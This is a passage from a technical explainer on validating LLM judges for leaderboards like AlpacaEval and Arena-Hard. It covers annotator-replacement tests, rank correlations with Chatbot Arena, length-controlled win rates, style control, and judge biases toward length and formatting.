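The margin ε lowers the bar for the judge because it is cheaper and faster than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The researcher repeats the procedure for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

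If the judge wins 20 of 100 items, draws 55 and loses 25, then ρ_f is 0.75 and ρ_h is 0.80. The judge is five points behind, well within the 20-point margin for experts, and the test gives p = 0.014. If it did equally well against the other two annotators, it would pass, although all three were slightly better than the judge. With only 60 items and the same proportions, p would be 0.045. That is below 0.05, but the judge would fail because three such results are not enough after the correction. A failure can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that there were too few items.

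Calderon and colleagues applied the test to 120 MT-Bench comparisons with labels from three of the experts. None of the six models they tried, all from 2024, beat even one expert. GPT-4o came closest, doing as well as or better than a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items. By a rough calculation, a judge exactly as good as the experts would pass 70 to 80% of the time with about 82 labels per expert. The six failures are therefore some evidence that the models were worse than the experts, but they all depend on the same few labels. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it beat an average of 40% of the experts in random subsets of 100 items, which is not far from passing.

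Zheng and colleagues had concluded from the same benchmark that a judge can match experts. They compared average agreement rates, whereas the alternative annotator test rejects a judge unless the data show it is good enough.

The result can also depend on what the experts are rating. In another of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts rated, on ten traits, answers to questions from queer teenagers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed overall. All six models did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four other traits, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. AlpacaEval asks its judge for one overall preference, so a win rate wouldn't show this kind of weakness.

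Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models and found that nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended margin is largest for experts, because their labels cost the most, so a judge can be further behind experts than behind crowd workers and still pass.

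### When people hardly agree with each other

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with individual annotators, so each annotator must label a fair number of the items the others label. Preference datasets often have only a few labels from each of many people. For these datasets, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces single labels instead of a whole annotator.

Their procedure, published in November 2026, draws a random sample of items with replacement, and three human labels for each. It measures how well the three labels agree, swaps one of them for the judge's label, and measures again. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of annotators. If R_h is the agreement of the human panels and R_m that of the mixed ones, the judge passes when hundreds of repetitions show with 95% confidence that

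R_m > R_h − 0.1 · (1 − R_h)

In words, the judge may increase the disagreement by at most 10%.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The dataset mattered more than the model. In MultiPref, the text dataset closest to AlpacaEval's task, people rated how strongly they preferred one answer to another, and R_h was 0.28. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised agreement to 0.33, while swapping in GPT-5.6 Luna's lowered it to 0.24.

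One image dataset came with correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. However, people agreed very well on those images, with an R_h of 0.88.

The test breaks down when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows as R_h falls. Imagine a judge that picks labels at random, in the same proportions as people do. Three labels form three pairs, and after the swap only one pair is still human, so the agreement drops to a third of its old value. The random judge meets the condition whenever

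R_h / 3 > R_h − 0.1 · (1 − R_h)

which is true for any R_h below about 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6 to 12% of runs between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92% of runs below 0.05. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

That rules out much preference data. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their own datasets of preferences between generated outputs, and in the physicians' ratings of verifiability. AlpacaFarm's workers, at roughly 0.23, would only just qualify. Human agreement could easily be too low when two strong models give similar answers, so the test is least useful for comparing models ranked close together on a leaderboard.

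A pass also means only that the judge fits the pool of annotators as a whole. When Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group with different preferences, a judge that followed the small group rarely passed if the large group dominated, even when its ratings were less noisy than the people's. In a real dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people, four models passed for the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. A judge that fails in one group may just share the majority's preferences, without making any factual error.

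Neither test can detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators, such as a bias towards style. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by taking one trusted expert's labels as the standard and testing whether the judge or a non-expert matches them more often. This variant would suit AlpacaEval's 2023 labels well. If an expert checked the facts in 200 of the 650 comparisons that four crowd workers had already labelled, there would be about 50 labels per worker to compare with the expert's, which is above the test's minimum of 30.

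## Agreement between leaderboards and human rankings

A judge can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank models much as people do. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the Arena voters, but its ranking of the nine models had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with theirs, meaning it reversed two of the 36 pairs of models. Claude Opus 5.5 reversed six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest kappa, reversed 15. A judge's errors damage its ranking more when there are many of them and, above all, when they favour particular models.

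### Errors that cancel out

Suppose that people would prefer a model's answer to the reference model's on a share p of the instructions, and that the judge gets any verdict wrong with probability e, whichever model it is judging. The model wins when people prefer it and the judge is right, and also when people prefer the reference and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

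If the judge's error rate e is below 0.5, a model with a higher true win rate p always has a higher expected measured win rate. The expected ranking therefore stays the same, but the gaps between models shrink. With e = 0.3, true win rates of 60% and 50% appear as 54% and 50%, a gap 0.4 times its true size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of instructions, so detecting the smaller gap takes about six times as many instructions (1/0.4²) as detecting the true gap would.

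*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a score has only two levels, such as win and loss, a judge preserves the ranking of models if it beats chance and has the same error rates for every model. The judge can misjudge wins and losses at different rates, and those rates can be unknown.

With three or more levels, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the judge's average verdict is 0.8 on true wins, 0.4 on true ties and 0.2 on true losses. Model A wins 40% of its comparisons and loses the rest, while model B ties 90% and loses 10%. B's true score is higher, 0.45 to 0.40, but the judge's scores average 0.44 for A and 0.38 for B, even though its average verdict for each true outcome is the same for both models.

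### Errors that favour particular models

Even with only wins and losses, the order can reverse if the judge's error rates on wins and on losses differ between models. For example, suppose model A has a true win rate of 60% and model B has 50%. If the judge gets 30% of A's wins and 30% of its losses wrong, A scores 54%. If it gets 20% of B's wins and 40% of its losses wrong, perhaps because it is biased towards B's style, B scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60%, ahead of A. The judge is wrong on 30% of comparisons for both models, so an agreement percentage wouldn't reveal the problem. Using more instructions wouldn't correct the order and would make it look more certain.

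A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with AlpacaFarm's crowd workers more often than the ChatGPT judge does. But according to AlpacaEval's documentation, the rule's ranking of nine models has a Spearman correlation of only 0.27 with the workers' ranking, compared with 0.72 for ChatGPT's. The reason seems to be that the rule's errors all favour models that write long answers, whereas many of ChatGPT's errors are closer to random. The documentation warns that correlations over nine models are not very reliable, so the size of the difference means little.

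Han and Kim's results show more directly that extra verdicts can't correct this kind of error. They took the 23 pairs of models in which voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time, and drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts. With 25 verdicts, Haiku reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 pairs. The human votes needed samples of at least 50 to do so on eight of the pairs. On eight pairs, Opus 5.5 did not reliably match the voters at any sample size tested. It ranked an older Claude model, Opus 4, fourth of nine, while the voters ranked it seventh. More verdicts from Opus 5.5 would not have brought its ranking of Opus 4 closer to the voters', though the comparison can't show which ranking was right.

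Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that the usual tests of judges miss such errors because they ignore which model wrote each answer. *JuStRank* instead averages each judge's scores by model and compares the resulting ranking with a human one. Across 48 judges, it measures bias for or against particular models, and decisiveness, the tendency to widen the gap between strong and weak models.

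Under the formula above, a judge's errors narrow the gaps between models. Errors in human votes narrow them too, so a judge that errs less often than the voters shows wider gaps than they do. Its decisiveness can then look like exaggeration, as it may have with the judges of medical answers.

### AlpacaEval's published correlations

For version 1.0, the documentation reports a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between the judge's win rates and the crowd workers' over 22 models. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the win rates themselves, rather than their ranks, fall on a straight line. The formula e + (1 − 2e)p is linear in p, so a judge that errs at random 30% of the time would still have a correlation of almost 1, given enough instructions. A high Pearson correlation is therefore good evidence about the order of models and the relative size of the gaps between them, but it doesn't show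 that a 54% win rate from the judge means 54% from people.

For version 2.0, Dubois and colleagues used the 38 models that AlpacaEval shared with Chatbot Arena. The raw win rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Arena's ranking, and the length-controlled win rate had 0.98. In terms of ranks, models were typically about four places from their Arena position before the adjustment and about two places after it. (These are root-mean-square distances, calculated from the formula for rho.)

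A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, gave p = 0.07 for the improvement, so a real improvement is likely, but the result does not meet the usual 5% threshold. The developers also considered several other ways to correct for length. If the correlation with Arena influenced their choice, the 0.98 figure is slightly too high.

### A wide spread of models raises the correlation

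If people rank ten models and a benchmark swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, it puts all five pairs in the wrong order. No model moves by more than one place, though, so rho is still 1 − 60/990 = 0.94. For the top four models alone, the same swaps give a rho of 0.6. With 38 models and 19 such swaps, rho would be above 0.99.

Statisticians call the drop in correlation within a narrower group range restriction. It affects scores as well as ranks. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation S and the benchmark adds independent errors with standard deviation E, the Pearson correlation is

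r = S / √(S² + E²)

If a benchmark's errors are 5 points, r is 0.97 when the standard deviation of the models' scores is 20 points but 0.71 when it is 5 points, even though the benchmark is equally accurate in both cases.

The 22 models that the crowd workers labelled varied very widely in quality, and the correlation is lower among models that are closer together. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, a post by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, reported a Spearman correlation of 0.91 between the length-controlled win rate and Arena's rankings for 20 of Arena's top models in April 2024. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98 at about the same time. LMSYS used only votes on English conversations, which may explain part of the difference. Two versions of a team's own model would be much closer in quality than the range of models in either study.

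### Tests on stronger models

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the parts of an automatic ranking one at a time: the instructions, the judge, the form of its verdicts and how they were combined. They ranked 18 models that placed high on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. The table shows Spearman correlations with the Arena ranking when each judge simply picked the better of two answers.

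| Judge | AlpacaEval's instructions | Arena-Hard's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |

With 18 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.91 runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.97, so none of the top three rows is convincing on its own. The pattern across judges is better evidence that Arena-Hard's instructions predict Arena's ranking more closely than AlpacaEval's do, as one would expect, since users typed those prompts into Arena. The researchers write that Arena-Hard's instructions always gave the higher correlation, but their results include exceptions. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers one at a time and the scores were converted into wins and losses, the correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's instructions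 and 0.72 on Arena-Hard's.

The form of the verdict affected correlation with human rankings as much as the choice of judge did. On AlpacaEval's instructions, asking for a five-point verdict instead of a choice between two answers lowered Llama 3.1 70B's correlation from 0.90 to 0.50 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.91 to 0.82. This fits the result that errors do more harm when verdicts have more than two levels, although the smaller models may instead have had trouble following the longer prompt. Qwen 2.5 72B, which did poorly at choosing between two answers, reached 0.86 when it scored them one at a time.

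The results supported AlpacaEval's basic design. Win rates gave nearly the same rankings as the Bradley–Terry model, and with strong judges, comparing each model only with GPT-4 worked about as well as comparing every pair of models.

Gao and colleagues then recalculated Kendall's tau for close pairs only, leaving out pairs that Arena could not separate. For GPT-4o with AlpacaEval's instructions, tau fell by 0.25 when the models were within about 40 Arena points of each other, which means that the judge ranked an additional one in eight pairs in the opposite order to Arena. At a 40-point gap, voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

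They also ranked 12 judges by how often they picked the answer people preferred, and again by how well they ranked models. The two rankings of judges differed substantially even when both came from the same AlpacaFarm labels. Anyone building a leaderboard should therefore test candidate judges on how well they rank models as well as on single comparisons, although reliable rankings need many more models than most human datasets contain.

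*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's April 2025 ranking of 23 models, which Arena had adjusted for answer style. The right-hand column below is a new calculation from the paper's published scores and covers only the 16 models that Arena ranked highest.

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho, all 23 models | Spearman's rho, top 16 |
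|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.74 |

All three benchmarks and the Arena voters ranked the same seven models last, which accounts for most of AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena. Among the other 16 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking and Arena's is only 0.30. The 95% interval is wide, from about −0.25 to 0.7, but it excludes anything near 0.98.

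Length control didn't improve agreement here. It made almost no difference against the style-adjusted ranking, and the raw win rate agreed slightly better with the unadjusted ranking (0.84 versus 0.82). The earlier improvement was measured on other models, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to expect the same gain everywhere.

Every benchmark in the study that uses a judge correlated less well with Arena than it did at release, and Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. Developers may also have trained their models with AlpacaEval in mind, which would raise them more on its leaderboard than on Arena's. IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether answers obey precise instructions, reached a correlation of 0.92 without a judge. Across such a wide range of models, almost any decent test of general ability will correlate well with Arena,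 so a high correlation is weak evidence that a judge shares people's preferences.

### Separability and confident agreement

A rank correlation does not reflect how uncertain a benchmark's ranking of each pair of models is, so LMSYS proposed two further measures when it introduced Arena-Hard. Both use 95% confidence intervals, which LMSYS computed by resampling the comparisons.

Separability is the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement covers only the pairs that Chatbot Arena separates. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark separates the two models in the same order as Arena, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if it doesn't separate them. The agreement score is the average over these pairs.

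| Benchmark | Spearman's rho | Separability (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.94 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.91 | 83.2 | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | 0.91 | 22.6 | 26.1 |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval have the same rank correlation with human rankings, but AlpacaEval usually shows which of two models is better, while MT-Bench leaves most pairs undecided.

Separability alone doesn't measure whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. The longer-answer rule, for example, would separate wordy models from terse ones with great confidence. Agreement penalises wrongly ordered pairs, but combines them with undecided pairs in a single score. An agreement of 81% could mean that 81 of 100 pairs were right and 19 undecided, or that 90 were right, 9 wrong and 1 undecided. The second benchmark would be more useful only to someone who can tolerate errors in exchange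 for fewer undecided pairs.

LMSYS therefore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a benchmark gives that model A is better than model B and the outcome according to Arena (1 if A is better, 0 if not). Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11, where lower is better. AlpacaEval scored worst because it gave high probabilities to the wrong order for some pairs. Rankings from 20,000 random Arena votes scored 0.08, so by this measure a run of Arena-Hard predicted Arena's full ranking about as well as those votes did.

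These comparisons come from the makers of Arena-Hard, who built it from Arena's own prompts. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024), which introduces another competing benchmark, reports separability of 73% and agreement of 64% for AlpacaEval, 80% and 76% for Arena-Hard, and 84% on both measures for the new benchmark. The percentages suggest that the test had only ten models, or 45 pairs. If so, AlpacaEval separated three fewer pairs than Arena-Hard. A new benchmark usually comes first in its own makers' comparison, as length-controlled AlpacaEval did in 2024.

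### How reliable is Chatbot Arena?

All these figures rest on the assumption that Arena's ranking is correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that it systematically favours a few large companies. Some providers could test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena also showed proprietary models to users more often and removed fewer of them.

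Private testing inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will, on average, score about two standard errors above its true value by chance. New votes after the release would gradually remove this error, but not the advantage of a version that its developer had tuned to Arena voters' taste, because that version really does win more votes.

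Arena data can also help with such tuning. The paper reports that even limited extra data improved results on Arena-Hard by up to 112% in relative terms. Since Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, the same training could raise a model's scores on both leaderboards and keep the correlation between them high, without making the model much better at anything else.

Arena's operators had responded to complaints about Llama 4 earlier that month. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its battles, promised to add Meta's public release, and changed their policies. This addressed the labelling of one model but not the paper's wider complaints about private testing and unequal access to data.

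AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena is still good evidence that it could predict Arena's ranking in early 2024. It is weaker evidence that AlpacaEval identifies the better model, because voters and judges may both reward long, well-formatted answers. Some apparent errors by the judge may also be errors in Arena's ranking. If a company has tuned a model to please voters, a judge that ranks it lower could be right.

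Arena, as the site is now called, has since grown to more than 82 million votes, according to its June 2026 report. More votes reduce random error but not bias from selective testing or shared taste. In July, Arena introduced a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account, which may help with answers that are attractive but wrong. The same month, it began publishing automatic "AutoEval" scores for new models without enough human votes yet. Anyone who validates a judge against Arena needs to leave these scores out, or the test will partly compare one automatic rating with another.

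### Do AlpacaEval's instructions still separate models?

AlpacaEval's instructions were reasonably representative of how people used the Alpaca demo. Its documentation cites a comparison from AlpacaFarm in which win rates on the test set and on real requests from the demo had an R² (the square of Pearson's correlation) of 0.97. But the demo's users were trying out a small model in 2023, and a wide spread of models presumably raised the figure too. The documentation warns that the instructions may not represent advanced uses, and that this probably makes the best proprietary models look closer to open models than they are.

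Strong models are hard to tell apart on simple instructions. LMSYS tested this by having a language model rate prompts on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. It then compared GPT-4 with Llama 70B on 50 prompts at each rating. GPT-4's lead grew as the prompts met more of the criteria. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may favour GPT-4 because the two models are related, but LMSYS saw a similar trend between two Claude models and between two Mistral models.

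Liu and colleagues found many near ties when GPT-4o compared 15 models with a reference. GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers in 58.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's instructions and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. Position bias in GPT-4o must explain some of this, but the instructions also seem to matter.

AlpacaEval can still produce large gaps between strong models. In Liu and colleagues' data, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a length-controlled win rate of 57.0% and Llama 3.1 405B had 39.2%. With 805 instructions, sampling error could hardly explain a gap of nearly 18 points, yet Arena's voters ranked Llama 22nd and Gemini 41st. Adding more instructions of the same kind would not help with pairs like this, because AlpacaEval already separates the models clearly but puts them in the opposite order to the voters.

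Those models are now old. AlpacaEval's instructions can probably still distinguish a capable model from a very weak one. But its leaderboard includes none of the best models of late 2026, so nobody can compare its ranking of them with people's votes. The results from 2025 give little reason to expect a close match.

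## Experiments on length, style and self-preference

To find out why a judge prefers one answer to another, researchers have changed one feature of the answers at a time, such as their length, and measured how much the scores change. A high correlation between a leaderboard and human votes doesn't explain those preferences.

### The same model at three lengths

Dubois and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0's reference model, under three different prompts. With no extra instruction it scored 50.0%, because its answers were then the reference answers. It scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The 41-point difference between these two scores came from one sentence in the prompt.

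An instruction like this can also change how models rank. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost the same win rate, 15.7% and 15.8%. Prompting only Claude for more detail would have put it 8.6 points ahead, and prompting only GPT-4 would have put GPT-4 ahead by 7.5 points.

AlpacaEval's developers knew about their judge's preference for longer answers from the start, but they didn't correct for it because people had a similar one. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the version 1.0 judge preferred the longer one 68% of the time and crowd workers 64%. The preference also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose the longer answer 60% of the time with AlpacaFarm's prompt and 74% with one from LMSYS.

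The leaderboard then showed that developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that would probably not work on people. The crowd workers had compared only short answers, and people who prefer 200 words to 100 may not prefer 1,000 to 500.

### The length-control regression

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and then remove the part that depends on length. The regression predicts the probability q that the judge prefers the evaluated model m to the reference model b on instruction x:

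q = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m,b · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t), turns any number t into a probability, and zero becomes one half.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the reference.

In the length term, Δ is the length of the evaluated model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so extra length matters less once an answer is much longer than the reference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.

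The instruction term accounts for the reference model being harder to beat on some instructions than others, perhaps because it is especially good at coding. The difficulty of an instruction is γ_x, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much the evaluated model's results depend on it. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

Fitting has two stages. The first is a joint regression on all models, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, which gives one difficulty value for each instruction. The second keeps those difficulties and fits θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a model does not change the scores already on the leaderboard. With 128 models and 805 instructions, there are about 103,000 verdicts from which to estimate 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 parameters.

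Finally, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over the instructions:

winrate_LC(m, b) = 100 · E[logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)]

Suppose a model's general advantage is −0.4, its length coefficient is 1, and its answer to an instruction of average difficulty (γ_x = 0) is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted probability of a win is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term it would be logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model is favoured to win only because its answer is longer.

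The formula keeps two properties of the raw win rate. If the two models swap roles, θ_m − θ_b, ψ_m − ψ_b and Δ all change sign. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the length term also changes sign, and so does the whole sum. Since logistic(−t) = 1 − logistic(t), a win rate of 40% then becomes 60%. If a model is compared with its own answers, every difference is zero and the result is logistic(0), exactly 50%. Adding another term that changes sign in the same way, such as the difference in the number of lists, would preserve both properties, but dividing the win rate by answer length would not.

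### What length control changed

The length-controlled scores of GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. For some other models the improvement was smaller.

| Model | Concise: raw → controlled | Standard: raw → controlled | Detailed: raw → controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
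| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

Dubois and colleagues summarise the effect with the standard deviation of a model's three scores relative to their size, which fell from about 25% to 10%. But the gap between the older GPT-4's scores for concise and detailed answers hardly shrank, from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. A concise prompt alone would still move that model from second place in the table to fourth.

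Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since brief answers can leave out something useful. The correction may also be too weak. When nearly all of a model's answers are shorter than the reference answers, the regression has few comparisons at equal length, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length effect.

Truncated answers can make the length-controlled win rate far too high. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. Most of the resulting answers were useless, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

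Adding a penalty for large values of φ (regularisation) reduced the problem by making the fit attribute poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. The win rate of the truncated answers fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, while the win rates of ordinary models barely changed.

Two other corrections had been proposed. A length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one on instructions where the model's answer is longer and one on instructions where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

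| Method | Relative spread across the three prompts (%) | Points gained by truncating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26 | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 10 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15 | 40.8 |

The balanced version fails because a truncated model has very few long answers, and those few good ones count for half its score. Length control had the smallest spread and the highest correlation with Chatbot Arena (0.98), but normalisation was less affected by truncation.

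### Should length count?

Length control treats the effect of length as a distortion, but a longer answer may be better because it covers more. If the judge prefers an answer for a useful extra example, the regression can attribute part of that preference to length and remove it. Few users would ask how models compare at equal length, because they read the answers a model actually writes, and a model that habitually leaves things out is less useful to them. The adjusted score also doesn't measure how good a model's answers would be if it wrote shorter ones.

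Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a limitation and call it a simplifying assumption. They defend it by arguing that an evaluation should put content before style, and that people usually take a score to describe a model rather than a model and its prompt. This is a good argument when a researcher wants to know whether a new training method did anything besides make answers longer. It is weaker for someone choosing a finished product, who might reasonably prefer to see the raw win rate and the average answer length.

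In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to separate useful length from padding by making 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was not supposed to be better. He scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may have no length preference.

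He also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. The five judges chose the complete answer with 88% to 100% accuracy. Three of them therefore seem to reward both completeness and padding, and a correction based on length alone can't separate the two.

*Reliability without Validity* reports almost no preference for length in any of 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was between 0.0004 and 0.0103 for every judge. These values are surprisingly low, because even a perfect judge would show a positive correlation if the better answers tended to be longer. They are also all smaller than the variation expected from chance alone, which is typically about 0.02 with the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons. An artefact of the calculation seems more likely than 21 judges with no length preference. The paper also warns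 against generalising the result to other prompts and tasks.

### Style control in Arena-Hard

Length is only one aspect of style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper on Arena-Hard, describes a correction for four features: the length of an answer and its density of headings, bold text and lists, all written in the markup language markdown. The correction extends the Bradley–Terry model:

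P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · Z)

The β values are the models' strengths, Z contains the differences in the four features, and γ contains their estimated effects. The difference in each feature f is (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), which is then put on a common scale. With this formula, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, whereas AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike.

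The researchers tested the correction by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Extra instruction | Arena-Hard score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Chatty tone | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the ordinary score by nine points but did not help after the correction. The researchers conclude that manipulating length or markdown cannot raise the style-controlled score.

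The row for extra markdown suggests that the correction can also go too far. The formatting raised the ordinary score by only 0.4 points, but the corrected score is 6.8 points below that of the same model with no extra instruction. This is probably because the correction uses the same γ for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each one. The correction therefore deducts the average benefit of markdown, even if this model gained almost nothing from it.

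Chatbot Arena applies a similar style adjustment to its human votes. Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with that adjusted ranking was 0.95 without its own style control and 0.99 with it. Judges and voters can therefore agree very closely once both rankings are adjusted for style, but this doesn't settle how much weight style should have.

### Style against correctness

If a judge gives more weight to presentation than to facts, a wrong but polished answer can beat a correct one. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this on Arena-Hard in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They prompted the judge to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a model's overall score and its style score was 0.999, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

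These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts. A judge's overall preference for an answer might instead have raised its style score, especially since style is the vaguest of the five criteria.

A second experiment is more informative because it altered the answers. Feuer and colleagues made the same change to every answer from their highest-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

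| Change to every answer | Loss of score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96 |

Most people would dislike the sarcastic answers too, so the last row is weak evidence of bias. The contrast between the second and third rows is more worrying. The compressed answers were supposed to keep every factual claim, yet their score fell almost five times as much as that of answers with a serious error. The judge may have missed many of the errors, or noticed them and given them little weight. Either way, the score hardly changes when a model becomes less accurate.

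Soumik gave LLM judges 50 pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain text. The share of preferences for markdown minus the share for plain text was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so he also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the LLM judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by ten points or more, but that can't explain the gap between 57% and 97%.

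Newer judges are much better at finding errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked the correct answer in about 96% of JudgeBench's pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Repeating Feuer and colleagues' experiment with one of these judges would probably show a larger penalty for wrong facts. However, JudgeBench doesn't measure how a judge weighs a small error against better presentation, which AlpacaEval's instructions often require.

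### Three judges, one ranking

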